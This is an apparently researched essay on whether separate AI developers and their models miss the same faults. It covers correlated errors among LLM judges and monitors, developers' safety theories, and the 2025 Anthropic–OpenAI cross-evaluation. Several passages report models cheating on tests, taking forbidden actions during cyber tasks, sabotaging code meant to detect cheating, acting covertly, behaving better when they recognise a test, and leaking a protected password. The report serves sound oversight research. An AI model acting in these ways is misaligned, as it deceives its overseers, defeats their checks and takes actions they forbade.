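Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI systems that write software. They used 23 models, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and asked each to write one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures had been independent.

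Changing the programming language made almost no difference to joint failures. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found 426 in Pascal, 424 in Python and 424 in Rust. Only 429 inputs had joint failures in total, so nearly the same inputs must have been involved in each language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but Knight and Leveson had thought that ambiguity played no part in their students' shared faults.

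Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average. So a group either avoided the shared faults or failed on most of the inputs they affected. This looks more like a common cause than like faults that vary smoothly in difficulty, and it means that which programs are grouped together matters more than how many.

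Voting among programs also seems to help more when they come from different models than when one model writes them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems. A vote among five programs from different models modestly raised the share of problems solved completely, from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

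### From programs to AI developers

The experiments are good evidence that separate developers don't automatically make different errors. They also show that a second or third version can be worth having even when it shares many of the first version's errors. It is harder to judge how much of this applies to developers who check each other's AI models.

The students never looked at each other's programs. Two students who both forgot about the 180-degree angle would fail on the same inputs, but one of them might have noticed the omission after reading a program that handled it. A rival AI developer can examine another developer's system for faults and concentrate on the situations where it expects trouble. But a tester may share the programmer's misconceptions. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson with eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely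 to find the faults that made programs fail together.

The programmers also had a common specification, and the researchers had a trusted program that could mark each answer right or wrong. AI developers have neither. Each company decides for itself how its model should behave, and the documents describing that behavior leave out much of what people would call a safety fault. If one company's model refuses a question about a dangerous virus and another's answers it, the difference may come from the companies' policies rather than a mistake. If both models answer, comparing them won't reveal a problem, even if both companies would regret the answer once they understood what it made possible.

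Without a clear pass or fail, nobody can calculate a joint miss rate for AI developers as Knight and Leveson did for their students. Even with a clear pass or fail, experiments could not measure the rarest failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can show that separate versions of life-critical software fail independently.

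## Whether AI models from different developers make the same mistakes

Safety faults have no answer key, so researchers can instead give the same exam questions to models from many developers and count how often the models get the same ones wrong. The results are relevant to cross-checks because developers already use language models to grade answers during training, score other models' work and monitor for misbehavior after release.

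### Agreeing on the wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public leaderboards that record how each model answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the paper counts how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

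When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would give 33%, because each question has three wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. When one model checks another, these shared errors matter most, because matching answers give nobody a reason to look closer.

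Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement was 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

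Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

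The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. The observed agreement accounts for how much probability each model gave to each option, so a pair that split 51–49 and 49–51 doesn't count as a complete disagreement. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty explains little of the trend. In a preliminary analysis, they also concluded that using designs such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer behind most language models, "may not be enough to increase diversity".

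Both studies assume that independent models would spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. Exam writers include tempting wrong options on purpose, so even unrelated models would often choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues also point out that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are nearly right. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the questions. The source of the similarity makes little difference to somebody relying on a second model to catch an error, but it makes it harder to predict how similar the models' mistakes would be on a different kind of task.

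This similarity affects how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after an adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for Llama). Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too, and underrate stronger models by marking correct answers as wrong.

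### Panels of judges

Using several judges could dilute these biases if the judges had different ones. The nine judges that Kohli found to be equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people.

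The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and it ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge, a Qwen model, got 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. However, picking the best judge requires an answer key.

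All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges gave differing wrong answers on 22 of the 51 but the same wrong answer on the other 29, so comparing their answers would not have revealed those 29 errors.

Ambiguous sentences can't fully explain the models' shared errors. Kohli did choose many of the sentences because people disagree about them, and a judge that departs from the majority of annotators isn't always clearly mistaken. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same three sets of questions. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.46.

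An Amazon study got a better result from judges whose errors were about as correlated. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used models from seven developers to check product data, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They gave each model three sets of instructions, which made 21 judges. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the panel was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. Three judges from different developers also did better than one model with three sets of instructions (91.8% compared with 89.9%).

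The scoring probably overstated the panel's accuracy. The product data came with labels generated by another program, and experts reviewed a label only if the panel's majority disagreed with it. The researchers accepted the other 88.9% as correct, so the panel got credit for any wrong label that its majority endorsed. In a later audit of 400 such labels, an expert overturned 12, which implies that the panel's real accuracy was nearer 93%. Correcting for this would remove some of the panel's lead over the best judge, whose score would fall by less because a single judge is sometimes right when the majority is wrong. Even so, the comparison with Kohli's results shows that a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. Whether it beats its best member also depends on how good the members are and which errors they share.

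### What a different family is worth

A *model family* is a line of models from one developer, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. If separate developers have different blind spots, two models from different families should share fewer errors than two from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. A joint miss occurred when two models accepted the same false claim. The researchers used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognize true claims from a model's internal activity, to get each model's verdict from that activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was lower for pairs from different families (0.26) than for pairs from the same family (0.36), but the joint miss rates were similar (8.9% and 9.8%). With another type, the correlation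 was again lower across families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but the joint miss rate was slightly higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

Changing the family can reduce only about half of the joint misses. The probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, so the other half would have occurred by chance even if their errors were unrelated. Two of the five families each contained only one model, a rather inaccurate one that could appear only in mixed pairs, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. With the first type of probe, mixing families cut the joint misses due to correlation from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while those expected by chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Even this gain of about one point was no longer statistically clear when they compared only models of similar size. Joint miss rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

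When Gorbett and colleagues used probes instead of the models' written answers, joint misses fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, although the probes' errors were, if anything, slightly more correlated. Nearly all of the improvement came from each checker making fewer errors, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%.

Suppose developer A and its checker each miss 20% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of faults get past both. Replacing the checker with an equally good one from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. Reducing the original checker's miss rate to 15% instead lowers it to 8.1%.

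But this result depends on the checkers being fairly poor. If each checker misses only 1% of faults, nearly all the faults that both miss are due to the correlation between their errors. Lowering that correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 then removes 27% of these joint misses, while having the checker miss a quarter fewer faults removes only 14%. So a checker from a different model family could be worth more to careful developers than Gorbett and colleagues' figures suggest, if it lowers the correlation by as much when error rates are low. Nobody has shown that it does, and there is some reason to doubt it, because models become more similar as they become more accurate.

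*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the family gap in more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that it was also small, especially on harder questions.

| Study and task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: true and false claims, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
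| Gorbett and colleagues: true and false claims, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Scarinci and colleagues: product data | 0.53 (same model, different instructions) | 0.34 |
| Chen: mixture of easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen: harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The Amazon study has the widest gap because its same-family pairs are one model with different instructions. In the other rows, the gap is 0.02 to 0.10. For two checkers that each miss 20% of faults, a gap of that size would change the share of faults that both miss by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

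If the developer's name is a poor guide to which models fail together, similarity in how they write might be a useful one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models from 20 providers the same ordinary chat requests and ran pairs of responses through a file-compression program. Two responses with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. Tieman and Markou removed the effects of length and the mix of characters, then used what remained to measure how different two models are.

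Pairs that were further apart on this measure chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated sets of test questions. The average correlation was −0.22, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity in what the responses meant. Tieman and Markou then ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most varied. In a majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because the available models differ so little.

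### Questions that every model gets wrong

Besides comparing pairs of models, Chen counted how often a whole group failed on the same problem. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

A standard statistical model that used only the average correlation between pairs predicted 2.1%, and a version fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. The predictions were accurate for two AI models but fell further short as the group grew. A common cause would produce this pattern. Part of the excess might instead come from a mistake in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make all 67 models look wrong at once.

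Eighteen models also all failed on the same five of 63 difficult programming problems, although their errors were much less correlated on average than in mathematics. Someone choosing checkers by pairwise correlation alone would have expected few such failures.

The form of the question also made a large difference. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions with a list of options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then asked 79 of these questions without the options, and all the models tested failed the same ten, or 12.7%. In a large group, at least one model will usually pick the right option by luck. Safety testers get no list of options, so multiple-choice results probably understate how often a whole group would miss something. However, a panel of five AI judges graded the written answers, and if those judges share errors, they may have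 rejected some good answers.

People can notice that a solution is wrong even when the models fail to solve the problem. If 67 models give 40 different answers to a mathematics problem, a person comparing them can tell that most are wrong without knowing which is right. Chen's figure limits what anyone could achieve by choosing among the models' answers, but it doesn't measure how many errors would go unnoticed.

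### From models to developers

These findings apply most directly when one developer uses another's model as a grader or monitor. The checking model will often accept errors it would have made itself, and the fact that it comes from a different developer is weak evidence that it has different weaknesses. The experiments may understate how often models share errors. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims from existing datasets, and they note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

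The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the organizations share blind spots, because in every experiment a researcher chose the questions and gave them to all the models. A rival developer might contribute most by asking a question that the first developer never thought of. Exam scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models wouldn't measure whether either company's staff would think to check if a model leaves failed tests out of its work reports. People at the rival company can also study logs, build new tests and follow up a suspicious result for weeks, which a model answering one question at a time can't do.

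There is some evidence that models can share many factual errors and still behave differently. In Gray Swan's tests, leading models differed widely in how often they cheated. The tests measured the models' own faults, not their ability to find faults in other models, but a developer whose model rarely cheats may have learned something the others have not.

On the other hand, the more testing a developer hands to language models, the more that testing is subject to the errors the models share, like those of the judges in the capitals experiment. Two companies with very different staff could then miss the same fault.

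Most of the models in these studies are now out of date. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, and even the GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Chen's study have successors. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that better models' errors were more alike, which suggests the problem may have grown since. But they compared stronger and weaker models in existing collections and did not follow the leading developers over time. The later studies used different tasks and measures, so their correlations don't establish whether the trend has continued.

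How much independence a consolidated program would lose also depends on how many kinds of model it kept. Chen compared repeated answers from a single model with answers from several models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the mixture. When three answers were combined, the mixture's accuracy was about 2.7 percentage points higher on average. A program that used copies of one model to check each other would therefore lose a good deal of independence. One that trained several model lines might do nearly as well as separate developers, judging by the small gaps between families in the table. But those gaps were measured on models that today's developers happened to build, and no experiment has yet compared such models with ones that a single organization designed to have different weaknesses.

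## How different the leading developers are

Companies whose models fail on the same exam questions could still catch each other's safety faults if their staff look for different things. That depends on how the companies build and test their models, who owns the companies, and what they expect to go wrong. The leading developers publish a good deal about their tests and safety theories but little about their designs and data, so for those two, much of the evidence comes from older models.

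### What they build and test with

Nearly every leading language model is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Many are also *mixture-of-experts* models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Google describes Gemini 2.5 this way in its 2025 technical report, and OpenAI used the same approach in gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Moonshot says in its 2025 report on Kimi K2 that the model's design is similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese model. Anthropic keeps Claude's design secret and OpenAI does the same for its flagship models, so these models may differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

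The hardware varies more. Google trains on its own chips, while Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. But a shared supplier can pass on a fault. In September 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's poor answers to a bug in the compiler for Google's chips. The bug sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next word.

The leading developers' training data overlap heavily. The 2025 system cards (safety reports that accompany new models) for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 list almost the same sources: the public internet, data from other companies, and material from users and paid workers. Some developers also have data that their rivals lack, such as Google's YouTube videos and SpaceXAI's posts from X.

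All the leading developers first train a network to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. New methods spread fast among the developers. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had reasoning models within about five months.

Companies also use some of the same tests. Both 2025 system cards include results on virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, and each company let Apollo Research, which specializes in AI deception, test an early version of its model. Shared tests make results comparable, but a gap in one affects everyone who relies on it. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search records of other models' work for cheating. It treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases.

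Developers differ more in which dangers they test for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it formally tracks and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also covers manipulation, along with models that copy themselves and agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. A rival with a longer list may find a fault that a developer missed simply because the developer had no test for it.

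The leading developers have different ownership structures but similar commercial incentives. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which makes most of its money from other businesses. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, and Anthropic set up a trust in 2023 to choose some of its directors. However, Google is an investor in Anthropic, and in November 2025 Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic too. All three developers sell chatbots and coding agents to much the same customers, so they have similar reasons to fix the faults customers notice and neglect the rest.

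### What each developer expects to go wrong

Anthropic's safety theory is mostly about character. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to shape its models' values, the company says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because a model trained to follow a rule may learn something broader. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help even when this doesn't serve the user might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. Anthropic still tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values, because training may have given Claude bad values without Claude or anyone else noticing.

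Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides some support for this theory. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it began to misbehave in other ways they had not trained. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. People who hold this theory have reason to investigate small dishonesties that others might treat as ordinary bugs, but they may be slower to notice harm from a well-meaning model that misunderstands its situation.

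OpenAI relies more on written rules. Its *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, includes a chain of command that puts the company's rules first, then instructions from businesses that use the model, then instructions from users. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI teaches models such rules. OpenAI shows a model the relevant rules, has it reason about them as it answers, and uses a second model to select the best examples. It then trains on those examples with the rules removed, so that the model has to remember them. In a later stage, a judge model rewards answers that follow the rules. The judge can't see the model's reasoning, because rewarding the reasoning might teach the model to hide its intentions.

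A written rule is easy to turn into a test, so OpenAI should quickly notice when a model breaks one. It is less likely to notice a mistaken rule or harmful behavior that no rule forbids.

Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on what happens if training fails. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defense. The first is to train the model well, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The second is to treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, by limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Monitoring can catch a dangerous action whatever the model's motives. It works less well when harm builds up through many steps that each look normal, or when the monitor is a language model that makes the same mistakes as the one it watches.

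LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, differs most from the other developers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger lies in building systems that pursue goals at all. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. The system would not act on its own, but it could estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. LawZero's researchers would be the most likely to see goal-seeking itself as a fault. Their approach offers less protection against people who misuse accurate answers, and nobody has tested it on a system as capable as the leading agents.

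If a model left failed tests out of its work reports, any of the three companies might find out: Anthropic by looking into small dishonesties, OpenAI by testing a rule about honesty, and Google DeepMind by comparing the reports with the logs. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test is harder to catch, but two companies have already found this problem using different methods. When OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly, such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests, according to Schoen and colleagues' *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). But the model's written reasoning showed that it had also become more aware of being tested, which may explain part of the drop. Anthropic's researchers suppressed signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests,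 according to its system card (2025).

This is a better argument for varied developers than the small differences in exam errors between model families. If models stopped reasoning in readable text, OpenAI's evidence would disappear, but Anthropic's method might still work. The variety is limited, though, because all three companies are building capable agents and plan to use other AI systems to help supervise them. They also share an interest in readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), co-written by researchers from all three companies and Bengio, urges developers to preserve it. The deepest disagreement is between these companies and LawZero, which has no leading model of its own, and competition among the leading developers has not produced a Scientist AI.

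### Why organizations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in an established field grow alike even when this doesn't make them more effective. Rules and powerful partners force some of the changes (*coercive* pressure). Organizations also copy others that seem successful, especially when they don't know which methods work (*mimetic* pressure). Professionals with the same education carry the same ideas about good practice from one employer to another (*normative* pressure).

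Safety frameworks have spread through both imitation and rules. They typically list dangerous capabilities and the protections a developer will add when a model reaches them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to have a framework, and the European Union asked for one in its code of practice. Companies adopted frameworks before anyone could show that they prevent accidents, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect in such an uncertain field.

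The frameworks have made it easier for outsiders to notice when a company breaks its promises, but they also encourage companies to prepare for the same few dangers. Companies with similar frameworks may still work quite differently, as the opposite decisions about persuasion show. The spread of frameworks is therefore only weak evidence that blind spots have spread too.

Researchers at the leading developers have shared a background since the field's early days. The 2017 paper that introduced the standard method of learning from human feedback had authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, then joined Anthropic in 2024. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for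 Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

Staff moves between companies make them more alike, but they also let people act on disagreements. Anthropic exists partly because some of OpenAI's staff disagreed with its direction. In a single consolidated program, they could not have joined or founded a competing developer. New employees may also know which tests their former employer neglected, although confidentiality agreements can limit what they share.

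Developers can also imitate a rival by training directly on its model's answers, which is known as *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model trained this way can pick up Claude's mistakes along with its skills. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a model that was fond of owls generate lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists became fond of owls too. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different base models. Distillation between developers therefore probably passes on errors visible in the answers more readily than hidden traits.

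### Where the models differ

Even so, the leading models behave very differently. The table shows how often they cheated in Gray Swan's tests and how often they guessed in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among the factual questions a model didn't answer correctly. On the rest of those questions, the model usually admitted that it didn't know. The guessing rates for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and those for Anthropic's and Google's come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

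| Developer | Model | Cheating rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 59% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 55% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 50% |
| Google | Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% | 4% (Argon), 11% (Carbon) |

OpenAI's models cheat least but guess most, while Google's guess far less but cheat more. The ranking changes again for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. Opposite weaknesses like these would make a mixed group of developers valuable if each could teach the others what it does well.

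But a developer whose model has a high rate may already know about the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that models guess because developers grade them on accuracy alone, so a guess can only help. OpenAI thus published an explanation of the fault more than a year before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a higher guessing rate than GPT-6 Astra's 50%. A rival that pointed out the guessing would tell the company nothing new, but it could prove that a very capable model can have a lower rate. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to only about 5%.

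Cheating rates can also vary widely between versions from the same developer, so the developer's name is a weaker guide than the table suggests. Faisal reports a rate of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The estimates are also rough. Gray Swan ran 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. That range is narrow enough to separate Opus 5.5 from the worst models, but too wide to rank it confidently among models with similar rates.

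Models can also share a fault but reason about it differently. Every leading model that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but decided exceptions were acceptable. A monitor that looks for expressions of doubt might catch OpenAI's model but miss Anthropic's. The cheating is probably related to the developers' shared use of reinforcement learning, which rewards success on the task, although the tests can't establish the cause.

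### Two proofs in one day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that certain formulas cannot be calculated efficiently using only addition and multiplication. OpenAI published 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article.

The shared publication date shows little about how alike the companies are. OpenAI's release included 440,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean and Anthropic's included 73,000, so both had probably finished most of the work earlier, and OpenAI may have published when it did because Anthropic had. The content of the proofs is better evidence. 新智元 describes the two routes as different, while *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that they share some ideas but differ at key steps. Partial overlap is to be expected from separate teams that learned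 from the same mathematical literature.

A second proof is useful even when the first is correct. Lean can confirm every step, but it can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians meant. If two teams translated the conjecture separately, a translation mistake would go unnoticed only if both made it.

Another double discovery, in July, had a more obvious common cause. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of two University of California campuses, posted a proof about quantum encryption, and Seyoon Ragavan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a proof of the same result 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Both proofs started from the same talk and the same AI model, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Scientific American reported that both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Someone counting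 institutions would have counted two independent discoveries, even though the same model supplied the core ideas for both.

Shared successes are a poor guide to shared blind spots, because two very capable teams will often find the same true result. A large overlap can mean that they have found almost everything or that they search in the same places. An old method for estimating animal populations illustrates the problem. If developers A and B each find 80 faults, and 64 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64, or 100. That works if the searches are independent. If there were 100 faults but the developers' errors had a correlation of 0.4, the lists would share about 70, and the estimate would fall to 91. The developers would have found about 90 faults between them and would conclude that only one was left, when about ten were.

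The same uncertainty applies to the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They are withholding their techniques and the names of the affected algorithms. If they found the same weaknesses, each has good confirmation that they are real, and a third developer may soon find them too. If they found different ones, each company missed something the other caught, which would be much stronger evidence for the value of having two developers.

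## Whether developers find, report and fix each other's faults

A second developer with different blind spots makes the first one's system safer only if the first developer ends up repairing something. Developer B needs access to A's system and has to find the fault. B then has to tell A, or somebody else who can act, and A has to fix it. The chance of a repair is the product of four probabilities:

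chance of a repair = P(access) · P(finding the fault, given access) · P(telling, given that B finds it) · P(fixing, given that A knows)

In the earlier example, A's system has 100 faults, A misses 20 of them, and B would catch 48% of those 20. If B can test half of what A builds and reports 80% of the faults it finds, and A repairs 70% of those reported, the chance that a fault A missed gets repaired is 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 13%. The cross-check therefore removes fewer than three of the 20 faults. A consolidated program could match this by lowering its miss rate from 20% to 17.3%.

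These inputs are invented, but they show that access can matter more than variety. If B's errors were completely unrelated to A's, B would find 80% of the faults it looked for, and the cross-check would remove 4.5 of the 20. If B kept its existing blind spots but could test everything A builds, the cross-check would remove 5.4. If any of the four probabilities is zero, the cross-check removes no faults.

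### The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. To let the tests run, both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

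Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

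The other OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests, and sometimes gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons or planning terrorist attacks. All the models from both companies except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, and some went along with users' delusions. According to VentureBeat, the Claude models succeeded more often in a test of carrying out sabotage unnoticed, though this may only mean that they were more capable agents.

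OpenAI (2025) reported similarly mixed results for Claude. The Claude models were the best at following a business's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly ahead of o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On hard factual questions without web browsing, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers.

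In tests for scheming, which means deceiving people to achieve a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering. OpenAI also tried to extract secrets it had told the models to protect. In one case, Opus 4 identified the request as a classic trick and wrote that it shouldn't fall for it, but then printed the password.

Both companies cautioned against reading too much into the results, because they had tested the models in artificial situations designed to be difficult, which reveal little about how often the same behavior occurs in ordinary use. OpenAI also did not consider the comparisons exact, because it knew its own models much better than Claude and had used Claude only through a public API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model.

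A developer's existing tests may be poorly suited to finding a rival's faults. People hired to attack OpenAI's models had found conversations that made those models break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. Claude did well, as OpenAI expected, because the conversations targeted weaknesses in OpenAI's models. An attacker who started from scratch with Claude might have found different weaknesses. Automated grading also made the Claude models seem worse than o3 in one jailbreak test, but they were about equal once OpenAI allowed for the grader's mistakes.

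### How much of it was news

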